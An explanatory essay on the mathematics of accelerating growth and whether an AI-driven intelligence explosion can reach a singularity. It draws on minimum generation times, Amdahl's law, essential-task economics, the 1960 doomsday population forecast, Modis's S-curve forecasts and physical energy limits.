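Doubling times can also hide the difference. Suppose every round takes a year, and the level doubles once in the first round, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, and keeps halving. After five years the level has doubled 31 times and is about two billion times higher, but it remains finite however many years pass, because each round still takes a year. The shrinking doubling times in the 17-month estimate for AI software therefore do not show that a singularity is possible, since that would require the rounds themselves to get shorter.

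### Solomonoff's example with a shortest round

In Solomonoff's four-year example from 1985, machines design ever faster computers, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because new chips take that long to make however quickly the machines design them. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and end at year 3.75. Every later doubling takes three months. The fifth ends at year 4, when speed is 2⁵ = 32 times its starting value. Four more follow in the next year, so at year 5 speed is 2⁹ = 512 times its starting value. It keeps rising sixteenfold every year, which is exponential growth.

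| Shortest possible round | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 5 | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 times | 16 times | 2-fold |
| Three months | 32 times | 512 times | 16-fold |
| One month | 64 times | 262,144 times | 4,096-fold |
| None | infinite | no value | no value |

Any floor removes the singularity, but later speed depends heavily on how high the floor is. With a three-month floor, speed at year 10 is more than 500 million times the starting speed.

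### A fixed delay in deployment

Li and colleagues get a similar result from a continuous equation. They reason that an improvement does nothing for research until someone has deployed it, so the AI workforce at any moment depends on the software of D months earlier. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on the newest software. If B stands for A^β and C is a constant, the research loop equation becomes

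dB/dt = C·B(t − D)^r

Over any period of D months, the right-hand side depends only on software that existed before the period began. That software had finite quality, so progress during the period is finite. The same reasoning applies to every later period, so B never reaches infinity, whatever the value of r and however short the delay.

Growth is still double exponential whenever r is greater than 1, meaning that the logarithm of the level grows exponentially. With a delay of three months and the central estimates for AI software, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software 100 times as good as it was at the start would be 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months.

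The delay also matters long before this pattern sets in. Suppose software starts out improving at a rate that would double its quality in 4.5 months. Without a delay, the formula reaches infinity after about 17 months. (The previous section gave 19 months because it assumed that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months. Here it takes slightly less because growth accelerates from the first day.) With a three-month delay, solving the equation step by step shows that software is only about ten times as good as at the start after 17 months, about fifty times as good after two years, and several thousand times as good after three.

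The proof assumes that the delay is constant and that all of AI's contributions to research are subject to it. Li and colleagues say the proof does not cover a loop with an additional, instantaneous channel. Ord shows that a singularity becomes possible again if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough.

None of this makes very fast growth unlikely. Ord warns that AI could speed up its own development to a dangerous pace without changing the shape of the curve. If AI just made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

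### Where the minimum times come from

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI vary widely in length. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, could take decades. Developing a better way to train AI models takes months. An AI model can redesign its own scaffold, the software around it that organises its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI model good at research, so Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

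Training takes a minimum amount of time because it consists of many updates, each starting from the result of the one before. More computers can shorten an update only up to a point. Ord discusses a proposal by Eth and Davidson in which AI systems make each new generation faster to train. He agrees that this could shorten the time between generations for a while, but expects training time to reach a limit that further improvements cannot lower.

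Outside computing, research often can't go faster than the thing it studies. To find out whether a drug prevents relapses for five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years. Ten times as many researchers could run ten trials at once, but none of the trials would finish sooner. Building a factory adds another delay, because builders have to put up the structure before engineers can install the machines and then test them. People and institutions also take time to decide whether to adopt the result.

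Researchers can lower many of these floors. Some cancer trials measure whether tumours shrink, which can be seen within months, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. A good simulation might replace an experiment. But someone first has to check that the quick measure predicts the slow one, and that usually takes at least one slow study. Ord gives rough lengths for the loops, not measured minimums, and suggests that governments could require leading AI laboratories to report their generation times. Without such figures, the theorem provides much stronger support for the claim that growth stays finite than for any claim about how fast it could become.

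### Amdahl's law

A round usually combines steps that AI can speed up with steps that it cannot. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the consequence in 1967, when he was considering how much faster a program runs if several processors share the work. If a fraction p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

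Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent thinking, coding and writing and 10 spent waiting for an experiment. AI speeds up everything except the experiment.

| Speed-up of the other work | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 weeks | 1 |
| 10 times | 19 weeks | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 weeks | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 10 weeks | 10 times |

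If nobody can speed up 10 percent of the work, the work as a whole can go at most ten times as fast. Most of that benefit comes early. Speeding up the AI systems from 10 to 100 times human speed less than doubles the overall pace.

The three-month floor in Solomonoff's example has the same effect. The original round took two years, so rounds can shrink to no less than one-eighth of their original length. But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the project the same way. If thinking takes almost no time, researchers may do much more planning and simulation and so need fewer experiments. The 10 percent would then shrink, and the limit on the speedup would rise.

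### Essential tasks in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to a country's total output. William Baumol observed that when productivity rises quickly in some industries, their products become cheap and the slower industries take up a growing share of spending. Farming's share of output and jobs, for example, has fallen towards zero as its productivity has risen. Building on this observation, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth comes to depend less and less on the industries that improve fastest, and more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

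How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which expresses how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the quantities Y_i of the separate tasks into total output Y:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With σ = ½, the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2 + …. If there are two tasks and people do 2 units of each, output is 1. If machines then supply an infinite amount of one task, output rises only to 2, because people still do only 2 units of the other.

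Jones and Tonetti use the formula to calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of costs, with everything else unchanged. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = ½ this is 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law with an unlimited speed-up.

| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
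|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, one-third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of all tasks | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The first two rows are their examples, and the last applies their formula to a more extreme case. They prefer σ = 0.3, at which even infinitely productive cognitive work adds less than 20 percent to output. The calculation probably understates the gain, because it assumes that the people who used to do that work don't move to the tasks that are still scarce. Much of the dispute depends on σ. In the more extreme case, raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 changes the result from a near-tripling of output to a thousandfold increase.

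The history of computing offers some support for a low value. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, although its user is not 100 million times as productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Computers became extremely good at calculation, but other tasks then limited output.

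Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already had, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. On this estimate, most growth came from giving machines more kinds of work, as one would expect if the remaining human tasks were the constraint. The data are weak, however, because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

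They then simulate the future with a model in which automation also speeds up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. In their fast scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in this scenario becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task, but stays finite if people always have to do some of them.

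The fast scenario is best read as an illustration, because it starts with the economy growing at 4.2 percent, twice the actual rate. It still shows that essential human tasks delay the explosion until the last of them disappears, but do not prevent it. The simulation takes about 40 years to reach infinity, while a simpler equation with the same strength of feedback would take about 23.

### Whether AI could remove the slow tasks

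One reply is that AI will take over the essential tasks too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Human labour and computing power then add to each other, so output can rise in proportion to computing power even if the number of workers stays the same.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, explain why a bottleneck might lead to its own removal. In their model, AI learns a task from data that people generate by doing it. If a task is scarce and essential, the economy devotes more effort to it, which produces more of the data machines need to learn it. Machines can end up doing practically everything, and once owners reinvest in more machines, output reaches infinity at a finite date.

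The last tasks take a long time to automate. As long as the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, and stood at 10 percent after ten years, it would take ten more years to reach 5 percent and another twenty to reach 2.5 percent. People keep these tasks, even when machines can do them, because people do them more cheaply.

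Others expect particular kinds of work to be hard to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people will have to check what AI systems produce, so the cost of checking limits growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that solves an equation instantly while a person still has to choose which equation to solve. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, expects physical work to be automated last, because perception and movement take far more computing than reasoning. In his numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92 years.

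Those dates depend heavily on his assumption that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported for running AI models, the same example would give about 2.5 and 20 years. People who disagree about growth often disagree mainly about this kind of timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's work, accepts much of their reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because its author expects machines to take over the remaining tasks sooner.

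AI might also find substitutes for slow tasks, as when a company replaces a physical prototype with a simulation. In Aghion and colleagues' model, if σ is exactly 1, plenty of one input can compensate for a shortage of another, and a singularity does not require machines to do everything. Income can become infinite in finite time with machines doing half the tasks in both production and research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. If many slow tasks have substitutes, the low values of σ that economists infer from the past may be a poor guide to the future.

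These replies concern who does a task, or whether it has to be done, but they do not directly shorten the tasks that remain. If robots ran a five-year clinical trial from start to finish, human labor would not be the bottleneck, but the trial would still take five years. In the economic models that end in infinite output, each improvement also takes effect at once, so Ord's objection applies to them too. The objection would fail only if AI kept shortening every essential step without limit, or kept finding quicker replacements.

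### From human speed to levelling off

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a maximum level and derives a history with four phases. He assumes that each round improves AI by about the same percentage.

- **Phase 0.** People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
- **Phase 1.** AI systems take over more of the research, and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. The climb slows as the rounds approach their minimum length.
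- **Phase 2.** The rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher machine-speed rate.
- **Phase 3.** AI approaches a ceiling, whether physical or practical. Growth slows and levels off, and the whole of the later curve turns out to have been an S-curve.

Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor is in phase 1 until year 3.75 and then stays in phase 2, because it has no ceiling. During phase 1, its curve is identical to the one that reaches infinity at year 4. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on what happens in later rounds.

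The order of the phases is not certain. If AI reached its ceiling while the rounds were still getting shorter, phase 2 would never happen. And if each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, change would continue at a constant rate once the rounds reached their minimum length, like Russell's car at its top speed. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible, but that is a judgement about how AI research will go and does not follow from the theorem.

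### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Ord also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that no measure of AI can ever reach infinity. In the earlier example of the machine with ten faults, the average time between failures becomes infinite once the engineers have removed all ten, but this makes the machine 100 percent reliable, not infinitely capable.

He thinks METR's time horizon resembles this kind of measure. An AI model that could complete every task of the kind METR sets, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. But it might still learn from experience less well than a person does, or need far more examples to pick up a new skill. Another model could do the same tasks with much less computing power, or do harder ones. Even unlimited computing power might not produce good results in fields where AI has no clear way of telling a good answer from a bad one.

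An infinite time horizon would not set off an intelligence explosion either. A longer time horizon means that an AI model can manage longer tasks, not that it finishes a round of research sooner. The time horizon could therefore go to infinity while the generation time stayed at several months.

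## How past growth curves bent

Ord points out that no limited stretch of data can show whether growth is heading for a singularity. Old forecasts are therefore useful, because we can now compare some of them with what happened. In the most famous one, from 1960, three researchers calculated when world population, which had grown hyperbolically for centuries, would become infinite.

### The doomsday equation

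Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, began with a difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth and their numbers follow an S-curve. People can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore be better at producing food and avoiding hazards, and its growth rate would rise with its size:

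dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a and k are constants that have to come from data. The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that k = 0.99 fitted best. The rate of change was thus almost proportional to the square of the population, which gives a hyperbola:

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula reaches infinity at year t = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a stated margin of plus or minus 5.5 years. The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November. That was also von Foerster's birthday, which Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) takes as a sign that he was partly joking.

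The curve fit the population estimates well, typically differing from them by about 7 percent over a period in which population grew more than tenfold. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population data of their time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Extended backwards, the formula gives a believable 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

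The table compares the formula with the years in which population reached round numbers, and with the United Nations estimate for 2024.

| Year | Population on the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 billion | about 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |

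World population stayed ahead of the doomsday forecast for about three decades. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Yet Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", though the lead was almost gone by then. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still slightly ahead in 1994, but according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* it fell behind around 1993. In October 2026, a month before the forecast date, there were about 8.3 billion people. United Nations projections cited by IBTimes UK show the population peaking at roughly 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrinking slightly.

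The growth rate began to fall long before population dropped below the forecast. One estimate puts the peak at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and another at about 2.3 percent in 1963. The formula required only about 1.7 percent in 1968, so population kept rising further above the formula's forecast even after growth had begun to slow. The required rate passed 2.1 percent in about 1980, but population stayed above the forecast for more than another decade, so comparing only the population level with the forecast would have revealed the slowdown about 25 years late.

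### Falling birth rates

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought technology would continue to feed everybody, so they did not expect famine to stop the growth. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death." To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. They suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one method.

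The birth rate did fall by slightly more than half, mostly without such a mechanism. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that people evidently had a "peoplo-stat" built in. Surveys almost everywhere find that people want about two children.

In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Falling death rates had caused the earlier acceleration in population growth. Sanitation, better food and an understanding of germs kept more children alive, although parents were not having many more. That source of growth runs out once nearly every child survives. Families also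 tend to have fewer children once most of them live. Contraception, education and paid work for women lowered births further, as did the move to cities, where children cost money instead of helping in the fields.

Some demographers objected at the time that population could not double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Like Ord's minimum generation time, this does rule out an infinite population. But under the formula, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, so the doubling time would have dropped to nine months only in the spring of 2025, when there would have been about 120 billion people. Limits on how many children a woman can bear would have taken effect sooner. The objection correctly showed that growth had to stop, but it was almost useless for predicting when, because population left the curve decades before biology would have forced it to, and at a small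 fraction of the size.

The economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. He argues that its mistake was to treat the conditions of one period as a permanent law. Someone extending Neolithic trends from 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He finds no error in the mathematics, and notes that the hyperbola did better than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

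Birchenall thinks that people who now fear depopulation make the same mistake. He parodies them by applying Japan's natural decline of 0.77 percent a year to the whole world and predicting that the planet will be empty on 5 May 3108. (A steady decline at that rate would actually leave about two million people then, but the date, like von Foerster's, is not a serious forecast.) He extends the warning to AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without progress accelerating forever.

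### Why population and output grew hyperbolically

A formula that fitted for centuries probably reflected a real mechanism. Ediev suggests a feedback loop in which more people produced more knowledge, which improved survival and so increased the population. The economist Michael Kremer had modeled this idea in 1993, using two assumptions.

The first is that technology limits population. When people learn to grow more food, they have more surviving children until food per person is back where it started, so population N rises in proportion to technology A. The second is that every person has the same chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then improve technology at twice the percentage rate, so the growth rate of A is g·N, where g is a constant. Because N is proportional to A, it has the same growth rate, and therefore

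dN/dt = g·N²

This is almost exactly the equation von Foerster had found in the data. It also explains why output grew hyperbolically. As long as income per person stayed near subsistence, total output rose and fell with population.

The second assumption is crude. A few societies, such as ancient Greece, Song-dynasty China and Renaissance Italy, produced a large share of known inventions, while much larger populations elsewhere produced few. Kremer's model requires the assumption to hold only roughly and for the world as a whole, but cannot explain this clustering.

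The first assumption failed when families stopped turning higher incomes into more children. Better technology then made people richer instead of more numerous. The number of potential inventors no longer rose in step with technology, so the acceleration lost its main cause. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, David Roodman argues that any faster-than-exponential model that fits history well will tend to project the human system to infinity when extended. He thinks the speed with which population left its projected path should make forecasters humble.

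AI could restore the missing connection by making the workforce grow in proportion to technology again, through the research feedback loop. Li and colleagues therefore say that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software.

The connection could also fail again in a similar way. Parents had the means to raise more children but spent those means on other things. Owners of AI systems could likewise put a growing share of them to work for customers instead of on research. Li and colleagues show that if the share left for research falls as a power of software quality, an explosion requires higher returns. With the central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the acceleration disappears, even without a physical limit, if that share falls faster than A^(−0.28), where A is software quality. At that threshold, research would keep a little over a quarter of its original share by the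 time software was 100 times as good.

### Modis's argument that every exponential is an S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis believes that population was a typical case. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues against Kurzweil that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. He starts from the logistic law, under which the rate of growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room left to grow. A rumour, for example, spreads slowly at first because few people know it, and slows again once most people have heard it.

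The gap between such an S-curve and the exponential it resembled at the start depends only on the share of its ceiling that growth has reached. At a share p, the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). Some values from Modis's table show how slowly the gap opens.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
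| 20% | 25% | 5-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Modis considers a 15 percent gap between an exponential and an S-curve large enough for anybody to see. The gap reaches that size when growth is at 13 percent of its ceiling, which leaves room for about a sevenfold rise. He concludes that Kurzweil's supposedly explosive trends have only about one order of magnitude of growth left, too little for a singularity.

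The table alone does not support that conclusion. If a trend still looks exponential, it has probably reached less than 13 percent of its ceiling, so the remaining rise is at least sevenfold and could be a millionfold. Modis sets an upper limit on that rise with a rule of thumb from biology. A seedling shorter than a tenth of the full-grown tree is easily eaten or trampled, and he thinks a growth process below a tenth of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society. Computing already has such an impact, so by this rule it must be past a tenth of its ceiling.

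He supports the rule with three examples. By the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses in personal transport, cumulative American oil production was at about 7 percent of the ceiling he fitted. World population was at 8 percent of its ceiling when its rapid growth began in the nineteenth century, and transistor counts were at about 12.5 percent of theirs when he wrote. These percentages imply ceilings at most about 14 times the levels at those dates.

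For transistors, however, Modis chose the ceiling himself by requiring the curve to level off by the late 2020s. The earlier history of transistors contradicts his rule that growth has no serious impact until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. He lists the internet among the milestones of cosmic history and dates it to about 1995, when a desktop processor had a few million transistors. By 2012 the largest chips had more than a thousand times as many, so computing had a serious impact when transistor counts were still far below a tenth of their eventual level.

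### A count of milestones since the Big Bang

Modis also tried to measure change as a whole, which Russell's argument depends on but no ordinary statistic measures. He collected 302 turning points from lists by scientists and other writers, ranging from the Big Bang to the sequencing of the human genome. They fell into 28 clusters, which he treated as equally important milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change each brings is inversely proportional to the wait for the next, so half the wait means twice the change.

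Modis then fitted two curves to the change per milestone. The exponential curve predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic curve predicted them in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515, with change peaking in the mid-1990s. Modis wrote that if change were exponential, 2025 would have more milestones than the whole twentieth century, which has three on his list. By 2012 he could see no candidate for even the 2009 milestone, so he favoured the logistic curve.

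His curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in time, because the change roughly doubles from one milestone to the next and so the waiting time roughly halves, as in Russell's schedule. The fitted curve puts milestones six days apart by 2022 and reaches an infinite amount of change within the following year. Milestones have not been arriving every six days, which counts against the hyperbola. Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years does not imply such frequent milestones.

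The data are also weak, as Modis admits. One list came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment a biology professor posted online. Someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list as much as the internet did. He concedes that milestones could appear to crowd together merely because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

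It is also unclear how to score the forecast. If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 counts as the next milestone, it came thirteen years later than the exponential curve predicted and eleven years earlier than the logistic curve predicted. It may be too soon to judge, in which case the forecast has no result yet.

### Modis's forecasts and what happened

Modis's forecasts of particular quantities are easier to check. He successfully forecast the course of AIDS deaths in the United States while they were still rising steeply and some people feared for the survival of the species. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS's share of all deaths would reach a ceiling of 2.3 percent. The share levelled off just above 2 percent by 1995.

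He had less success with energy. In a 1988 chart, he projected that natural gas would gradually replace oil while coal declined. Twenty years later, he reported that coal had held its position at the expense of gas. He described the gap between projection and outcome as a pressure that environmentalists would eventually help to close, and did not conclude that the method had failed.

His 2012 paper contains three forecasts that bear directly on accelerating change.

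**American output.** Modis found that a logistic curve fitted the real gross domestic product of the United States three times better than an exponential one, by a standard measure of error. The fit put the economy almost at the curve's midpoint, after which the amount added each year should shrink, so he predicted that growth would progressively slow from 2013. He was right that growth had fallen below its earlier trend, since it had averaged more than 3 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century, but his prediction was wrong. The economy grew by about 2.4 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with a little under 2 percent in the previous decade, and the yearly additions got larger.

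**Internet use.** Modis believed the share of people online had already reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would rise little above 67 percent in the European Union. He expected the share in the rest of the world to rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. By 2024 about two-thirds of all people were online, and the share outside the United States and the European Union was above 60 percent even if everyone in those two places was online. Modis did expect a second wave once poorer countries had built the infrastructure, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

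**Transistors.** Modis expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold from their 2012 level before growth stopped. Nvidia's largest graphics processor of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors. The company's Blackwell processor of 2024 had about 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon, roughly fifteen times as many, so growth had already passed his limit. It had slowed, as he expected, to one doubling every three years, compared with one every two years under Moore's law, the long-standing trend in transistor counts.

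In all three cases Modis was right that the exponential was bending but wrong about how much growth was left. Growth can slow for a while without being close to its ceiling, but in a logistic formula it slows only because it is approaching one. His curve fit American output very well and still gave a wrong forecast, as von Foerster's formula had despite an error of only 7 percent on two thousand years of past data.

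### Chains of S-curves

Kurzweil replies, much as Russell does, that a new S-curve takes over when an old one flattens, so the chain as a whole can keep growing exponentially. Modis's own energy chart illustrates this kind of replacement. Wood, coal and oil each gained market share and later lost it to a successor, while total energy use kept rising. Kurzweil grants that the overall trend must eventually flatten, but he places this so far beyond the singularity that it hardly matters.

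Modis argues that a chain of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, called the envelope, which also saturates. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Each set of waves together traced one large S-curve. Successive waves become larger and longer during the first half of the envelope, then smaller and shorter during the second.

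Russell regards S-curves that come closer together as a sign of acceleration, but in Modis's scheme they can mean that a technology is nearly exhausted. Modis estimates that an industry has used up about 87 percent of its potential when its products last only 30 percent as long as they did at their longest. The size of each new wave could help decide between the two readings, because waves near the end of an envelope should each add less than the one before, whereas Kurzweil and Russell expect each to add more.

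Modis applied this method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longer than any other version, Vista had lasted 57 percent as long, and he expected 53 percent for Windows 7. He concluded that the technology was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and would end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years before its successor appeared, longer than XP. By Modis's rule, this moved the midpoint of the envelope from the early 2000s to the late 2010s. Using his table requires knowing which wave was the longest, which is certain only once the envelope is complete.

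His two historical examples also have a fixed limit that innovation may lack, since there are only so many stable elements and a country needs only so many railway lines. Envelopes saturate when they reach such a limit, but this does not show that useful ideas have one. Kurzweil's reply has the opposite weakness, since a long series of successors does not guarantee that there will always be another.

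### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

The height of a ceiling is hard to estimate because it barely affects the early part of the curve. While the level A is a tiny fraction of the ceiling K, the factor (1 − A/K), which slows logistic growth, is almost exactly 1 whatever the value of K.

Suppose two archives each start with 1,000 entries and grow by about 10 percent a year. One has room for a million entries and the other for a hundred million.

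| Year | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 100 million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 20 | 7,342 | 7,389 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 19,709 | 20,082 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 51,821 | 54,569 | 5% |
| 50 | 129,346 | 148,195 | 15% |
| 70 | 523,294 | 1,084,748 | 2-fold |
| 100 | 956,613 | 18,050,715 | 19-fold |
| 150 | 999,694 | 97,031,800 | 97-fold |

If the counts were as uncertain as von Foerster's population estimates, with errors of about 7 percent, the two archives would be hard to tell apart until about year 43. By then, both would have grown about seventyfold. The smaller one would still grow about fifteenfold, and the larger one more than a thousandfold. More frequent counts would help a little, but at year 20 the growth rates are 9.93 and 9.999 percent, and few records are good enough to show that difference.

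Real forecasters also have to estimate the original growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate can hide the first signs of a bend. In Modis's oil example, an exponential curve fitted cumulative American production about as well as a logistic one until 1951. By then production had reached about 20 percent of his ceiling, past the 13 percent at which the gap between the curves should have been obvious.

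Modis's work on population contains an even larger discrepancy. When he fitted a logistic curve to the years 1900 to 2009, it stayed below 10 billion people throughout this century. When he fitted one to the last two thousand years, the ceiling was 1,750 billion, which the world would reach around the year 2700. The same method, applied by the same person to the same quantity, thus gave ceilings more than a hundredfold apart, depending on where the data began. He estimated the uncertainty of the higher figure at up to 75 percent either way, which does not come close to covering the lower one. (He also says that population has reached 23 percent of the higher ceiling, but 6 billion is only about a third of a percent of 1,750 billion.)

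Choosing a different formula widens the range further. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of von Foerster's equation, finds that the curve still fits reasonably well if the date of infinite population is moved to about 2100 and k is raised to 1.17. Physics of Risk's companion article, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a ceiling to the equation, and this version also fits. Curves that reach infinity in 2026, reach it around 2100, or never reach it therefore all look acceptable against the population record.

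To predict where growth will stop, a forecaster has to study its causes separately from the curve. A demographer looking at births and deaths in 1960 could see that falling child mortality was driving population growth and that the child death rate could not fall below zero, even though the population was still rising faster than the formula predicted. For computing, a forecaster has to ask how much energy and matter each operation needs and how much of both is available.

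## Physical limits on how far growth can go

Almost everything people do uses energy, and physicists can calculate how much is available without fitting a curve to past growth.

### Energy use at 2.3 percent a year

World energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3 percent a year over the past century. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy considers what would happen if it kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, a rate he chose for convenience because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. He had rounded down from 2.9 percent for the same reason in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math.

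Murphy starts from present energy use of 18 terawatts (trillion watts). If that grew by 2.3 percent a year, in just over 400 years people would be using as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 1,300 years as much as the Sun's entire output. After another 1,100 years, they would need the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect that energy in time. Murphy offers the calculation to show how soon a modest growth rate leads to absurd results, not as a forecast. He thinks energy use will probably stop growing within decades as fossil fuels run down.

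Even a huge stock of fuel would not sustain exponential growth for long. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors might one day burn, to supply 15.8 trillion exajoules. At the world's current energy use of 633 exajoules a year, that would last 25 billion years, several times longer than the Sun will. If use grew by 2.3 percent a year, the deuterium would run out in about 880 years.

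### Waste heat

The Earth would become too hot well before the deuterium ran out. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth has to get hotter to lose more. Murphy puts this into a formula for the average surface temperature in kelvin:

T = ((S(1 − a) + p) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

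Here S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), a is the share that the Earth reflects (0.293), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to radiation. The term p is human power use divided by the area of the Earth's disc as seen from the Sun. The 33 is a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect. The table applies the formula to power use that grows tenfold each century from 14 terawatts in 2000.

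| Year | Human power use | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
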